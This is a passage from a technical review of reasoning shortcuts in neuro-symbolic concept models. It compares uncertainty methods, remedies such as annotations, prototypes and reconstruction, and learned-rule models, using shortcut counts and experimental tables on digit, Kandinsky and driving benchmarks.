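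bears was uncertain about every digit value except 0. At first sight this looks wrong for 1, because the training sums force the network to read a 1 correctly. But one of the task's two shortcuts also reads a 3 as a 1, so a reported 1 really is doubtful. No shortcut reads another digit as 0.

On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.14 on the concepts for moving forward and stopping, from 0.79 to 0.10 on those for right turns, and from 0.59 to 0.02 on those for left turns. For all 21 concepts taken jointly, it fell only from 0.84 to 0.58.

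An error of 0.37 is still high, but calibration error is an imperfect measure of awareness. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained 20 ordinary models on their XOR task, and 11 of them learned the flipped reading. The average of all 20 must have given that reading a probability of about 0.55, so it was almost as uncertain as it should be. But its most probable answer was nearly always wrong, so its calibration error was still 0.53. Part of the error that remains with bears may have the same cause.

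### Revealing concepts step by step

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues developed, need only one network. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, the model starts with every concept masked, meaning its value is still unknown. It then fills in the concepts over several steps, each time taking into account the values it has already chosen.

For the XOR input (1, 0), the model might first choose 1 or 0 for the first bit, with probability 0.5 each, and then set the second bit to the opposite value. Over many repetitions, half the answers are (1, 0), half are (0, 1), and none is (1, 1). The bits are dependent because the model chooses the second after the first. Each step can still treat the concepts it fills in as independent, so the method can reuse fast inference techniques that rely on independence.

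The training loss has three parts. One teaches the model to fill in masked concepts, another to fill in masked labels, and the last rewards high entropy among the concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that the method matches or improves on bears in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data. (Van Krieken is also an author of their survey.)

### Deriving the ideal uncertainty from symmetry

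Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf derived what an aware model should report when the shortcuts come from symmetries of the rules. They consider all reversible relabelings of the concepts that never change the label. If a relabeling turns one combination of concepts into another, nothing in the rules or labels distinguishes the two. An answer that favoured one of them would change under the relabeling even though the evidence did not. To stay the same under every relabeling, the answer must give equal probability to all combinations that the relabelings can turn into one another.

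This suggests a correction that requires no further training. If G is the group of relabelings and p is the trained model's concept distribution, the corrected distribution is

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ_(g∈G) p(g⁻¹ · c | x).

In the main experiment, the input was a single digit from 0 to 5. The digits 1 and 2 shared a label, as did 3, 4 and 5, while 0 had its own. An ideal model therefore assigns probability 1 to 0 when shown a 0, ½ each to 1 and 2 when shown either of them, and ⅓ each to 3, 4 and 5 when shown any of those. If the trained model assigns a total of 0.99 to the digits 3, 4 and 5, averaging over the relabelings gives each of them 0.33. The total stays at 0.99, so the label prediction does not change.

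| Method | Networks | Label accuracy | Calibration error on digits 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 99.6% | 0.588 |
| The same models, averaged over relabelings | 1 | 99.6% | 0.013 |
| Diffusion model, same training time | 1 | 99.3% | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model, ten times the training time | 1 | 99.7% | 0.021 |
| bears, best setting | 5 | 99.7% | 0.102 |
| bears, stronger push to disagree | 5 | 67.8% | 0.185 |

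The comparison favours the new method, which received the correct relabelings in advance. The diffusion model and bears had to become uncertain through training, and Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf reimplemented both. On the XOR task, the diffusion model had a calibration error of 0.060 for the bits, compared with 0.013 for averaging, and it never learned the labels in 2 of 20 runs.

The corrected model is also less informative than the table suggests. In both tasks, the relabelings connect all combinations with the same label, so the model divides the label's probability equally among them. Anyone could calculate this from the rules and the predicted label alone. Choosing too large a group of relabelings can even improve the calibration figure. When the researchers wrongly allowed 0 to swap with 1 and 2, the calibration error on digits 1 to 5 was 0.009, but label accuracy dropped to 83.5 per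 cent. They therefore recommend checking the relabelings against label accuracy.

The method cannot help with shortcuts that involve only collapses. For example, no reversible relabeling of the digits produces either of the two collapses in MNIST-Half, so the averaging would leave an overconfident model unchanged.

### Sets of possible concepts

Even well-calibrated probabilities may be hard for users to interpret. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, propose giving users a set of possible answers instead. Their method, COCOCO, builds these sets using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that guarantees their chance of containing the truth.

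The method calculates −log p for the true value in each example of an annotated calibration set that the model did not train on. This score is high when the model assigns the true value a low probability. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the threshold is roughly the score that 90 per cent of the examples do not exceed. For a new input, the prediction set contains every value with a score up to the threshold. The method builds such a set for the labels and for each concept, then forms all combinations of the remaining concept values.

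A revision step then removes each concept combination whose label is not in the label set, and each label that no combination in the concept set leads to. This step needs only one pass. If the rules are correct and each original set misses the truth at most 10 per cent of the time, each revised set contains the truth at least 80 per cent of the time. This guarantee is an average over inputs like those in the calibration set, so it does not apply to each individual image or to new conditions.

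When a model has learned a shortcut, its concept set is large. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog's top prediction for the two digits was right only 13 per cent of the time. The model often gave the true digits very low probabilities, which made the threshold so high that the concept set contained all 100 possible digit pairs for every input. The revision reduced the sets to 12.13 pairs on average, and they contained the true pair 90 per cent of the time.

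This reduction came entirely from the rules. The first set excluded no pairs, so the revised set contains every pair that adds up to one of the sums in the label set. The label sets had 1.55 sums on average, and each sum in this task has about eight digit pairs, so the revised set has roughly 12 pairs. The output correctly shows that the network's digits provide no usable information beyond the sum.

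The method works after training and does not change the model, but its calibration set needs concept annotations. In these experiments, the calibration set used a fifth of the test data. The method therefore makes good use of some annotations, whereas bears needs none.

### Choosing what to annotate

Uncertainty can also show which annotations would be most useful. Developers can request annotations for all the concepts in the image with the highest concept entropy, or for only the most uncertain concept in an image.

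The training set with only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 shows why this saves work. If a model gives equal weight to its 60 valid readings, images of a 2 or a 3 have six possible values each, with an entropy of log 6 ≈ 1.79. Images of a 4 or a 5 have ten, with an entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30. The first label to request is therefore for a 4 or a 5. Labeling the 4 also determines the 5 and leaves six readings. A label for a 2 or a 3 then leaves only the correct reading. An overconfident model would have an entropy near zero for all four digits, so entropy would give little basis for choosing which image to label first.

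The BEARS paper tested this on Kand-Logic, the task with coloured shapes. The researchers first gave DeepProbLog ten annotated red squares and then let it choose further objects for annotation. With BEARS, its concept accuracy rose above 90 per cent after 50 requests. Without BEARS, it levelled off at about 75 per cent, no better than with randomly chosen objects. Label accuracy was high in every case, so the researchers could not have used it to judge which annotations had helped.

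## What each remedy removes and what it leaves

A model that outputs low confidence for its wrongly learned concepts still has those concepts. To correct them, developers have to change the rules, the training data, the training objective or the architecture, which are the four factors in the counting formula. Adding data can be the simplest remedy, as it was with the extra sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8, but developers often cannot choose which combinations occur.

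The training set with only 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9 is small enough that the other remedies can be checked by listing every case. For a network that reads each digit separately, 60 readings fit both sums, and only one is correct.

| Added to the two sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| nothing | 60 |
| different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| a label for whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
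| one labelled image of a 4 | 6 |
| the product of the digits as a second label | 4 |
| one labelled 4, and different readings for different digits | 2 |
| product and comparison labels together | 1 |

These counts apply to a network that reads all images of a digit the same way and whose training fully optimizes its objective. Real networks often meet neither condition, so experimental results can be worse than the counts suggest.

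### New rules and new tasks

Designers can add a rule that the intended concepts obey and the wrong ones break. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule for the driving task that red and green lights exclude each other. The swapped model reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, so it breaks this rule in any scene with a pedestrian and a green light. If the training data contain such a scene, the swap no longer satisfies all the rules.

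Many other shortcuts remain. If the two lights never appear together, red light, green light and pedestrian form six possible scenes. An unrestricted network can map these scenes to concepts in 2² · 6⁴ = 5,184 ways that give the right action in all six. The new rule reduces this to 2² · 4⁴ = 1,024, and one of the remaining maps still labels every scene where the car has to stop as a red light and nothing else.

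Editing the rules requires no annotations, but someone has to find the missing rule, and there may not be one. For example, the rule of addition is already complete, and changing it would change the task. Designers can at least use the solver-based check by Takemura and colleagues to test whether an edited set of rules still allows a shortcut.

Training one extractor on several tasks has the same effect as joining their rules with "and". In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that a deterministic map minimises the average loss over all tasks exactly when it fits the labels of every task. Suppose the driving model also has to learn when an ambulance in an emergency may proceed, which is whenever there is no pedestrian. Of the 27 maps that fit the small stopping task, only 4 also fit this one. Three of these are still wrong, but only about whether there is a red light when there is a pedestrian.

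Some combinations of tasks exclude more wrong readings than others. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger excludes the reading of 2 as 4 and 3 as 1, because 4 is larger than 1. It still allows 14 wrong readings of the four digits, including 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Adding the product instead, as the survey recommends, leaves four readings that fit, although the survey states that only the intended one does. If the network reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, the sum is still 9 and the product is still 20. Exchanging 2 and 3 also preserves their sum and product. In general, a sum s and a product p determine two numbers, the solutions of t² − st + p = 0, but not their order, which the comparison label settles.

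Labels for both the sum and the product are enough to identify the digits if the pairs share digits. MNIST-AddMul has the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Only 0 belongs to both of the first two pairs, so it can be identified first, then 1 and 2 as its partners, and then 3 as the partner of 1. In the 2023 experiments, models trained on only one of the two labels misread digits, but with both labels DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss scored 99.8 out of 100 on the digits and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.3. This remedy requires a second set of labels, and many applications have no natural second task.

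### Rules as soft preferences

A rule that is usually true may have exceptions. If designers impose it strictly and a training scene breaks it, the model has to give that scene's true concepts zero probability. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use such rules as penalties instead. An ontology is a formal description of how concepts relate, such as the statement that red and green lights exclude each other. The method computes

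p(y | x) = Z_y / Z_all, with Z_y = Σ_(c with label y) p(c | x) · exp(−β Σ_j λ_j v_j(c)).

Here v_j(c) is 0 if the combination c satisfies rule j and positive if it does not, λ_j is the rule's weight, and β sets the overall strength of the rules. Z_all is the same sum over all combinations. With β and λ both 1, a full violation multiplies a combination's weight by e⁻¹, about 0.37. If a network assigns equal probability to "green light and pedestrian" and "green light and red light", the rule shifts the odds to 1 : 0.37.

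The penalty works only while the network's predictions are uncertain. Once the network assigns all its probability to "green light and red light", Z_y and Z_all reduce to the same single term, so the penalty cancels. The label then has probability 1 even though the concepts violate the rule. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge this in their proof. Soft rules steer training towards better concepts but don't change the number of optimal maps.

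Their clearest gain was on full digit addition, where the concept F1 score rose to 0.50, compared with at most 0.27 for the other methods without concept labels. The rules for this task included the order of the two digits, which the researchers had built into the data and which gives much the same information as a comparison label. Without the order information, the score was 0.26. One digit classifier shared by both images would have prevented this confusion, because it cannot swap the left and right digits.

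When the model also used the rules and its predicted label to choose the digits at test time, its average score was 0.92, and nine of ten runs came close to the correct digits. Much of the benefit therefore came from applying the rules after the network made its predictions. Randomly deleting rules reduced the score gradually, but adding a false rule that favoured the shortcut shifted the answers towards that shortcut.

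### Encoding the rules as matrices

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* keeps the rules but changes how the model computes with them. Each row of a matrix stands for one rule, and each column for a statement, such as "the images are a 2 and a 3", or its negation. Each network output corresponds to exactly one statement. If a rule requires n statements with truth values w₁, …, wₙ, the degree to which they all hold is

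max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

For truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, this gives 0.7. Violating a constraint makes an auxiliary statement true, which the loss penalises. The paper argues that because outputs are linked directly to statements, the correction goes to the output responsible, whereas fuzzy and probabilistic methods can satisfy a constraint with partial truth values.

The main test started with MNIST-Half, which has the digits 0 to 4 and four sums, and then added more sums. NeurASP is another neuro-symbolic system, based on a solver for logic programs. The table shows digit accuracy in per cent.

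| Training sums | Maps that fit | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original four | 3 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| also 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 97.4 | 68.3 |
| also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 99.3 | 99.5 |

Both wrong maps for the original sums read 0 and 1 correctly and misread every 2, 3 and 4. Zeros and ones make up 41 per cent of the test images, so a score of 41.1 is what a network with either shortcut would get. The matrix method evidently learned a shortcut in practically every run. (The program printed in the paper accepts only a 2 followed by a 3 for the label 5, which would reveal the digits. The paper's own count of three maps suggests that the experiments accepted other pairs too.)

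The sum 0 + 2 = 2 forces the network to read 2 correctly, and the older sums then determine 3 and 4. Low scores in the last two rows are therefore signs of failed training, not shortcuts. Even in the first row, scores of 0.2 and 19.1 are too low for any map that fits all the labels. The DeepProbLog runs in particular probably went wrong, since Song and Hoehndorf's version got every sum right on the original task. The experiment shows that the matrix method trains well when the labels determine the concepts, but not that it avoids shortcuts when they don't.

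The evidence is better for trivial satisfaction, a separate failure in which a network satisfies an "if–then" rule by never meeting its condition. In the task with unlabelled sixes, the matrix method recognised 92 per cent of them, while DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and NeurASP recognised none. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 98 per cent. The weighted-rule method of Li and colleagues, which had solved this task in their own experiments, recognised none here. When nines were the unlabelled digit instead, the matrix method recognised only 66 per cent of them.

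### A few annotated concepts

Concept supervision adds the loss −log p(cᵢ = gᵢ | x) for each annotated concept, where gᵢ is the concept's true value. In the two-sum data, labelling one 4 and one 2 is enough to rule out every reading except the correct one.

An annotation rules out fewer wrong maps if the network processes the whole scene at once. In the small driving task, fully annotating the frames that show only a red light reduces the 27 maps to 9, because this fixes the report for that scene only. Annotators have to fully annotate all three stop scenes to leave only the correct map. If they instead label only the red light, but in every scene, 4 maps remain, and the wrong ones misreport whether there is a pedestrian when the light is red. Marconato and colleagues note that, in the worst case, developers have to annotate every combination of concepts.

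Andolfi and Giunchiglia tried to make a few annotations go further by using prototypes. Their network turns each image into a vector z, and the prototype z_c of a concept value c is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of a value depends on the distance to its prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − z_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z − z_c′‖²).

If 2, 3 and 4 are the only possible values and the squared distances to their prototypes are 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training combines the labelled examples with the ordinary neuro-symbolic loss. Label supervision strengthens whichever admissible combination is already most probable. With prototypes, this tends to be the combination whose labelled examples look most like the images, so the first updates are more likely to favour the correct concepts.

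The supporting theorem assumes that the images form separable clusters. All images of one concept value must lie closest to the same prototype, and images of different values must lie closest to different prototypes, although these may be the wrong ones. One labelled example per value then excludes as many shortcuts as annotating every occurrence of it. The assumption alone excludes many shortcuts because it rules out collapses, leaving 36 readings for the two sums before anyone has annotated anything. A single labelled 4 then reduces these to two. He and Li's learnability theorem relied on a similar assumption about grouping.

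The experiments used one labelled image per digit on MNIST-EvenOdd and nine labelled examples on Kand-Logic. For comparison, Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary networks on the same examples and more than 150 altered copies of them. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100.

| Task and design | Labels only | Pretrained on the examples | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
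| MNIST-EvenOdd, Semantic Loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, Semantic Loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic, Logic Tensor Networks | 22 | 90 | 90 |

On Kand-Logic, nearly all of the improvement comes from the annotations rather than the prototypes. Its shapes and colours vary so little that an ordinary network can learn them from a few examples. Handwritten digits vary more, and the prototypes clearly helped with them. But the prototypes need examples of every concept value. When a value has none, the method places its prototype at random near the average of the known ones. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94 to 65 with one value unlabelled and to 42 with two.

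### Prototypes without a custom loss

A prototype model still needs a differentiable loss that encodes the rules of each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loss with a stored collection of valid solutions. For an image pair with the label 5, the method keeps several digit pairs that add up to 5 and scores them with the prototype probabilities. A random search called a Metropolis walk occasionally replaces one of these digit pairs with another valid pair.

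The scores become weights, which set the targets for the individual concepts. Suppose the candidates are (2, 3) and (4, 1), with weights 0.75 and 0.25. The target for the first image is then 0.75 for the digit 2 and 0.25 for the digit 4. The network trains towards these targets, and the same loss works for every task. The criteria for a valid solution differ between tasks, but a solver can list or sample solutions in advance.

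The researchers compared this with prototypes and the Semantic Loss, running each method ten times with one labelled image per concept value and altered copies of each image. The figures are concept accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Task | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Stored solutions with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 96.4 ± 6.3 |
| Visual Sudoku | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |
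| Kand-Logic | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 90.3 ± 2.2 |

The new method took about 14 per cent less training time on the digits and half the time on Sudoku. It was more accurate only on MNIST-EvenOdd, and that comparison depends on a weak result for the older method. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98 ± 1 per cent for the same combination of prototypes and Semantic Loss. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the wide spread in their rerun to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. If so, one labelled image per digit does not reliably prevent shortcuts, and the choice of image or the training settings may matter a good deal.

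Stored solutions did not help without prototypes. Two versions that lacked prototypes recognised only about 27 per cent of the digits on MNIST-EvenOdd and about 30 per cent on Sudoku. In another Sudoku test, removing the random walk made almost no difference, but keeping only one candidate per example reduced digit accuracy from 98.6 to 73.0 per cent. The prototypes and the choice among several candidates evidently matter more than the random walk, which adds much of the method's complexity. The stored solutions must also be representative, which is harder to ensure when the rules allow very many solutions.

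### Objectives that use no annotations

**Reconstruction.** A second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the image from the concepts. In the earlier count, perfect reconstruction rules out all collapses and leaves 36 of the 60 readings, including the original shortcut that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6.

In practice, the decoder also needs information about handwriting style, which the network passes through additional variables z. The proof by Marconato and colleagues assumes that these variables contain only style. If they also contain the shape of the digit, the decoder can draw a good 5 even when the concept is wrong. This may be why reconstruction failed to stop collapses in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, where all three designs still used only three of the ten digits. Street scenes pose a further problem because the decoder must rebuild an entire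 image, much of which has nothing to do with the concepts.

**Contrastive learning** alters an image slightly, for example by shifting it, and rewards the network for giving both versions the same concepts. It also pushes the concepts of different images apart. At best this has the same effect as reconstruction, and it requires no decoder. The alterations must preserve the concept. Turning a 6 upside down, for example, produces a 9. The usual method also pushes apart the concepts of two different images of a 4, which is wrong if the aim is to recognise digits. The survey lists no tests of this remedy against shortcuts.

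**Entropy maximisation** rewards a network for using all concept values equally often across a batch of images. This discourages collapses but does not favour any of the 36 distinct readings over the others, and no theorem shows that it reduces the count. It can also encourage errors. The two-sum data contain only four digits, so a network that used all ten equally often would have to misread some of them. On driving data, it would push the network towards predicting rare concepts in half of all frames.

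**Smoothing** keeps the network from becoming too certain, through either a temperature setting or a penalty on extreme outputs. This bounds the shortcut risk, which can grow without limit only when a network is nearly certain of wrong concepts. But smoothing doesn't favor the correct reading over the 59 wrong ones. An even mixture of two readings that fit the labels is smooth but still a shortcut.

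**Abductive pseudo-labels** are the revised concepts on which Abductive Learning trains its network. Suppose the network reads the 2 and the 3 as 4 and 2. The label 5 rules this out, and the nearest valid pairs, which change only one digit, are (4, 1) and (3, 2). If the reasoning step chooses (4, 1), the network is trained on the shortcut. Once it reads the images as 4 and 1, the sum matches the label and nothing is revised. All 60 readings are stable in this sense, so the result depends on how the method measures closeness and on where the network starts.

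### Processing objects separately

When a network processes each object separately, one object cannot affect how the network reads another. This is why separate processing removed every shortcut in the 2023 tests on exhaustive data. The network also applies what it learns about one object to all the others, so it needs fewer examples. With only the two sums, separate processing removes no shortcuts, because no digit occurs in both. It starts to help when sums reuse a digit, as in 5 + 5 = 10.

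The remedy requires splitting the input into objects. This takes no extra work with digit images, but a street scene requires an object detector or hand-drawn boxes, and the detector's mistakes become part of the training data. Separation also does not remove any ambiguity in the rules. Shortcuts remained in Kand-Logic even when separate networks identified the shape and colour of each object.

### Combining remedies

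On MNIST-EvenOdd, training results can differ greatly from what the number of valid readings would suggest. The task has 36 valid readings, which come from one free choice for the even digits and one for the odd digits. Annotating 4 and 9 fixes both choices, so only the correct reading remains. Perfect reconstruction alone leaves two readings, the correct one and one that reads all even digits as odd and all odd digits as even. The table gives the digit scores, out of 100, from the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, in which every network read the images separately.

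| Added to label supervision | Readings that fit | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 36 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| reconstruction | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| entropy | 36 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| annotations of 4 and 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| annotations and reconstruction | 1 | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| annotations and entropy | 1 | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
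| all three | 1 | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With annotations alone, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not learn even the two annotated digits, probably because a collapsed reading already fits the sums. If the network corrects only the 4, the sums that contain a 4 become wrong until it also corrects their other digits, so the label loss penalizes the correction. Entropy has no guarantee of its own, but it pushes the network out of the collapse, and the annotations, which have a strong guarantee, then work.

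The Semantic Loss benefited less, probably because its separate label output can fit the sums even when the predicted digits do not add up to them. Andolfi and Giunchiglia repeated these comparisons in 2025 and found the same pattern, with digit scores of 96, 31 and 98 when annotations and entropy were combined.

Other combinations conflict. Training on an annotated concept pushes its probability toward 1, but if smoothing limits every concept probability to 0.9, the loss on that concept can never fall below −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction, because a decoder that receives "half 2, half 5" lacks information it needs to draw the digit.

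Smoothing pushes the network to be uncertain about each image, while entropy maximisation acts on its average prediction over a batch. A network can be certain that one image is a 4 and another a 9 and still predict all digits equally often, so it can maximise entropy and match the annotations if the batch contains all the digits in equal numbers. Every extra term also has a weight to tune, and tuning it for label accuracy, as in the 2023 experiments, may favour weights that leave the concepts wrong.

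### The survey's comparison and real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies in their survey. In the table below, "yes" under a task means they report that the remedy prevented all shortcuts in that task, "no" means they report that it did not, and a dash means they list no test.

| Remedy | Needs extra annotations | Certain to lower the count | Digit addition | Kandinsky | CLE4EVR | BDD-OIA |
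|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Editing the rules | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| Several tasks | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Abductive pseudo-labels | no | no | yes | – | – | no |
| Entropy | no | no | – | – | – | no |
| Smoothing | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| Reconstruction | no | yes | yes | – | – | – |
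| Contrastive learning | no | no | – | – | – | – |
| Separate processing | no | yes | – | no | – | – |

The survey lists 26 of the 40 combinations of remedy and task as untested, and some of its entries are doubtful. It lists reconstruction as successful on digit addition, although its own text describes a shortcut that reconstruction allows, and the 2023 experiments found no benefit on MNIST-EvenOdd. It lists entropy and separate processing as untested on digits, although the same 2023 paper tested both. The "yes" for prototypes on CLE4EVR does not come from Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments, which did not include that task. A "yes" is best read as success on at least one version of a task.

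The last column matters most for practical use because BDD-OIA contains photographs of real streets. None of the four remedies tested on it removed all the shortcuts. The table below lists concept F1 scores, out of 100, from three studies. The studies used different networks and sets of concepts, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Labels only | Best result without concept annotations | Some or all concepts annotated | Trained directly on concept annotations |
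|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconato and colleagues (2023), 21 concepts | 39.4 | 48.1 (entropy) | 61.7 (with entropy) | 60.3 |
| Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 21 concepts | 8 | – | 16 (prototypes) | – |
| Song and Hoehndorf, six concepts | 30.9 | 36.2 (soft rules) | – | 45.6 |

The survey's "no" for concept supervision understates how well it worked. DeepProbLog with annotations reached a concept score of 60.5, or 61.7 with entropy added, which is as good as a network trained only to recognise the concepts. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from difficult images and unreliable annotations. For example, the concepts for left turns still collapsed under supervision because annotators had marked many of the necessary ones as absent. The annotations also lowered label accuracy, with the action score falling from 71.4 to 68.2.

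In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments, prototypes with 126 fully annotated frames doubled the average concept score and reduced the collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35. But the 8-point gain in concept score is smaller than the standard deviations, which were 13 points without prototypes and 15 with them. The assumption of separable clusters is also much less plausible for street scenes, where one frame can contain a pedestrian, a traffic light and many other objects.

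The methods published since July 2026 have not changed this. Song and Hoehndorf tested soft rules on a reduced version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a single decision, whether to stop or move forward. Soft rules scored 36.2, a statistically significant improvement over the 33.0 of the strongest alternative without concept labels, but still more than nine points below a fully supervised network. Action accuracy was about 77 per cent for all the methods. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work, and the matrix method has results only for images of digits.

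## When the rules are learned too, or the concepts come from a pretrained model

A neuro-symbolic predictor starts with correct rules and only has to learn the concepts, but in many applications nobody can supply the rules. For example, dermatologists can name the visible features of a skin lesion but have no formula for turning those features into a diagnosis.

Concept bottleneck models, the comparison models in several earlier experiments, learn both the concepts and the inference layer. This layer is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results, so users can see which concepts contributed most to a prediction. Some neuro-symbolic systems also learn their rules, such as Deep Symbolic Learning, which fills in a truth table with an entry for every combination of concepts.

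Developers usually train the extractor of a concept bottleneck model on concept annotations. If they have only labels, the model has to learn the concepts and the rules together, and it can learn wrong concepts and wrong rules that together still give the correct labels.

### Subtraction instead of parity

In their 2025 paper on learned rules, Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier parity task, which labels odd digit sums 1 and even sums 0. Suppose the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second reading from the first.

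| Pair | Example | Reading | First minus second | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | 4 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | 7 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | 7 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (not in training) | 2 and 7 | 0 and 1 | −1 | 1 |

The model gets every training label right with the wrong digits and the wrong rule. On the unseen kind of pair it outputs −1, which is not even a possible label. If the correct rule had been fixed, the same readings would have given the right answer here too, because 0 + 1 is odd. (The 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues describes the training pairs as those whose second digit is odd. That must be a slip, since an even first digit would then already give −1 during training.)

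### What counts as correct when the concepts have no names

When the rules are fixed, each concept has a name from the start. If the model also learns the rules, someone has to name its concepts after training. Two solutions that differ only in how their concepts are named must therefore count as equally correct.

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, a model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

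P changes the order of the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept one to one. The learned layer β undoes both changes and then applies the true rule β*. For example, a model for digit addition could label every digit d as 9 − d and learn the rule 18 − c₁ − c₂. It labels a 3 and a 5 as 6 and 4, and 18 − 6 − 4 is 8, the correct sum. Renaming the ten digit labels and adjusting the rule to match turns this model into the true solution.

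A joint reasoning shortcut is any other solution with the maximum label likelihood. The concepts, the rule, or both can be wrong. Even a model that learns the right concepts can learn a wrong rule when data are missing. For example, if no even digit comes before an odd one in the training data, 25 of the 100 entries in the truth table never occur. A model that reads every digit correctly can fill them in 2²⁵ ways, about 34 million, and only one of these is right.

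The definition of a joint shortcut is more lenient than the one for fixed rules. A driving model that swaps pedestrians and red lights does not have a joint shortcut, because the stopping rule treats the two alike and the swap only changes their names. Marconato and colleagues write that every ordinary shortcut can also be viewed as a joint one, but the swap is an exception. The swap is still dangerous if the developers keep the names they originally intended.

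### Counting pairs of concepts and rules

The count for fixed rules goes through all the concept remappings. With learned rules, it has to go through all pairs of a remapping and a rule:

Σ_(α,β) 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support} − C,

where C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics.

For the parity task with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the possible solutions can be counted by hand. Suppose the data contain all nine pairs and one network reads each image separately. It must keep 1 apart from 0 and 2, since otherwise pairs with different labels would look the same. Six readings keep all three digits apart, and the data then determine all nine entries of the truth table. Another six readings merge 0 and 2. These use only four entries, so the other five are unconstrained, which allows 2⁵ = 32 tables for each reading.

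That makes 6 + 6 · 32 = 198 solutions. The published counts also include solutions in which the model reports the two digits in reverse order, which doubles the number to 396. Twelve of these are the true solution under other names, and the remaining 384 are joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues extended their counting program to learned rules and got the same number. Their larger figures are estimates.

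| Digits in the parity task | Shortcuts with the rule fixed | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 6 | about 3,000 | about 4 × 10¹¹ | about 17,000 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

The very large numbers come mostly from table entries for concepts that the model never outputs, and these entries don't affect any prediction. When they are excluded, learning the rule barely changes the count for three digits but multiplies it by 16 for eight digits.

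As with fixed rules, a count of zero also excludes mixtures of shortcuts, provided the inference layer satisfies extremality. The labels then determine both the concepts and the rule, up to naming. This holds for digit addition with all pairs if one network reads each image separately. If the network merged 3 and 4, then 3 + 5 and 4 + 5 would give the rule the same input but have different labels. The network must therefore keep all ten digits apart, and the complete data then give the rule's output for every pair. Nobody has yet worked out how many examples this takes, and Marconato and colleagues list a statistical theory of joint shortcuts as missing.

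### Which remedies still work

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on addition and on parity. The data included all digit pairs, and the models processed the two images separately. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the learned values to the true digits as well as possible. To score a learned rule, they applied it to the true digits under the same matching. Each cell gives the F1 scores for labels, concepts and rules, out of 100.

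| Model | Addition | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rule supplied | 98 / 99 / – | 99 / 43 / – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 |
| Self-explainable network, with reconstruction | 97 / 80 / 75 | 99 / 49 / 53 |
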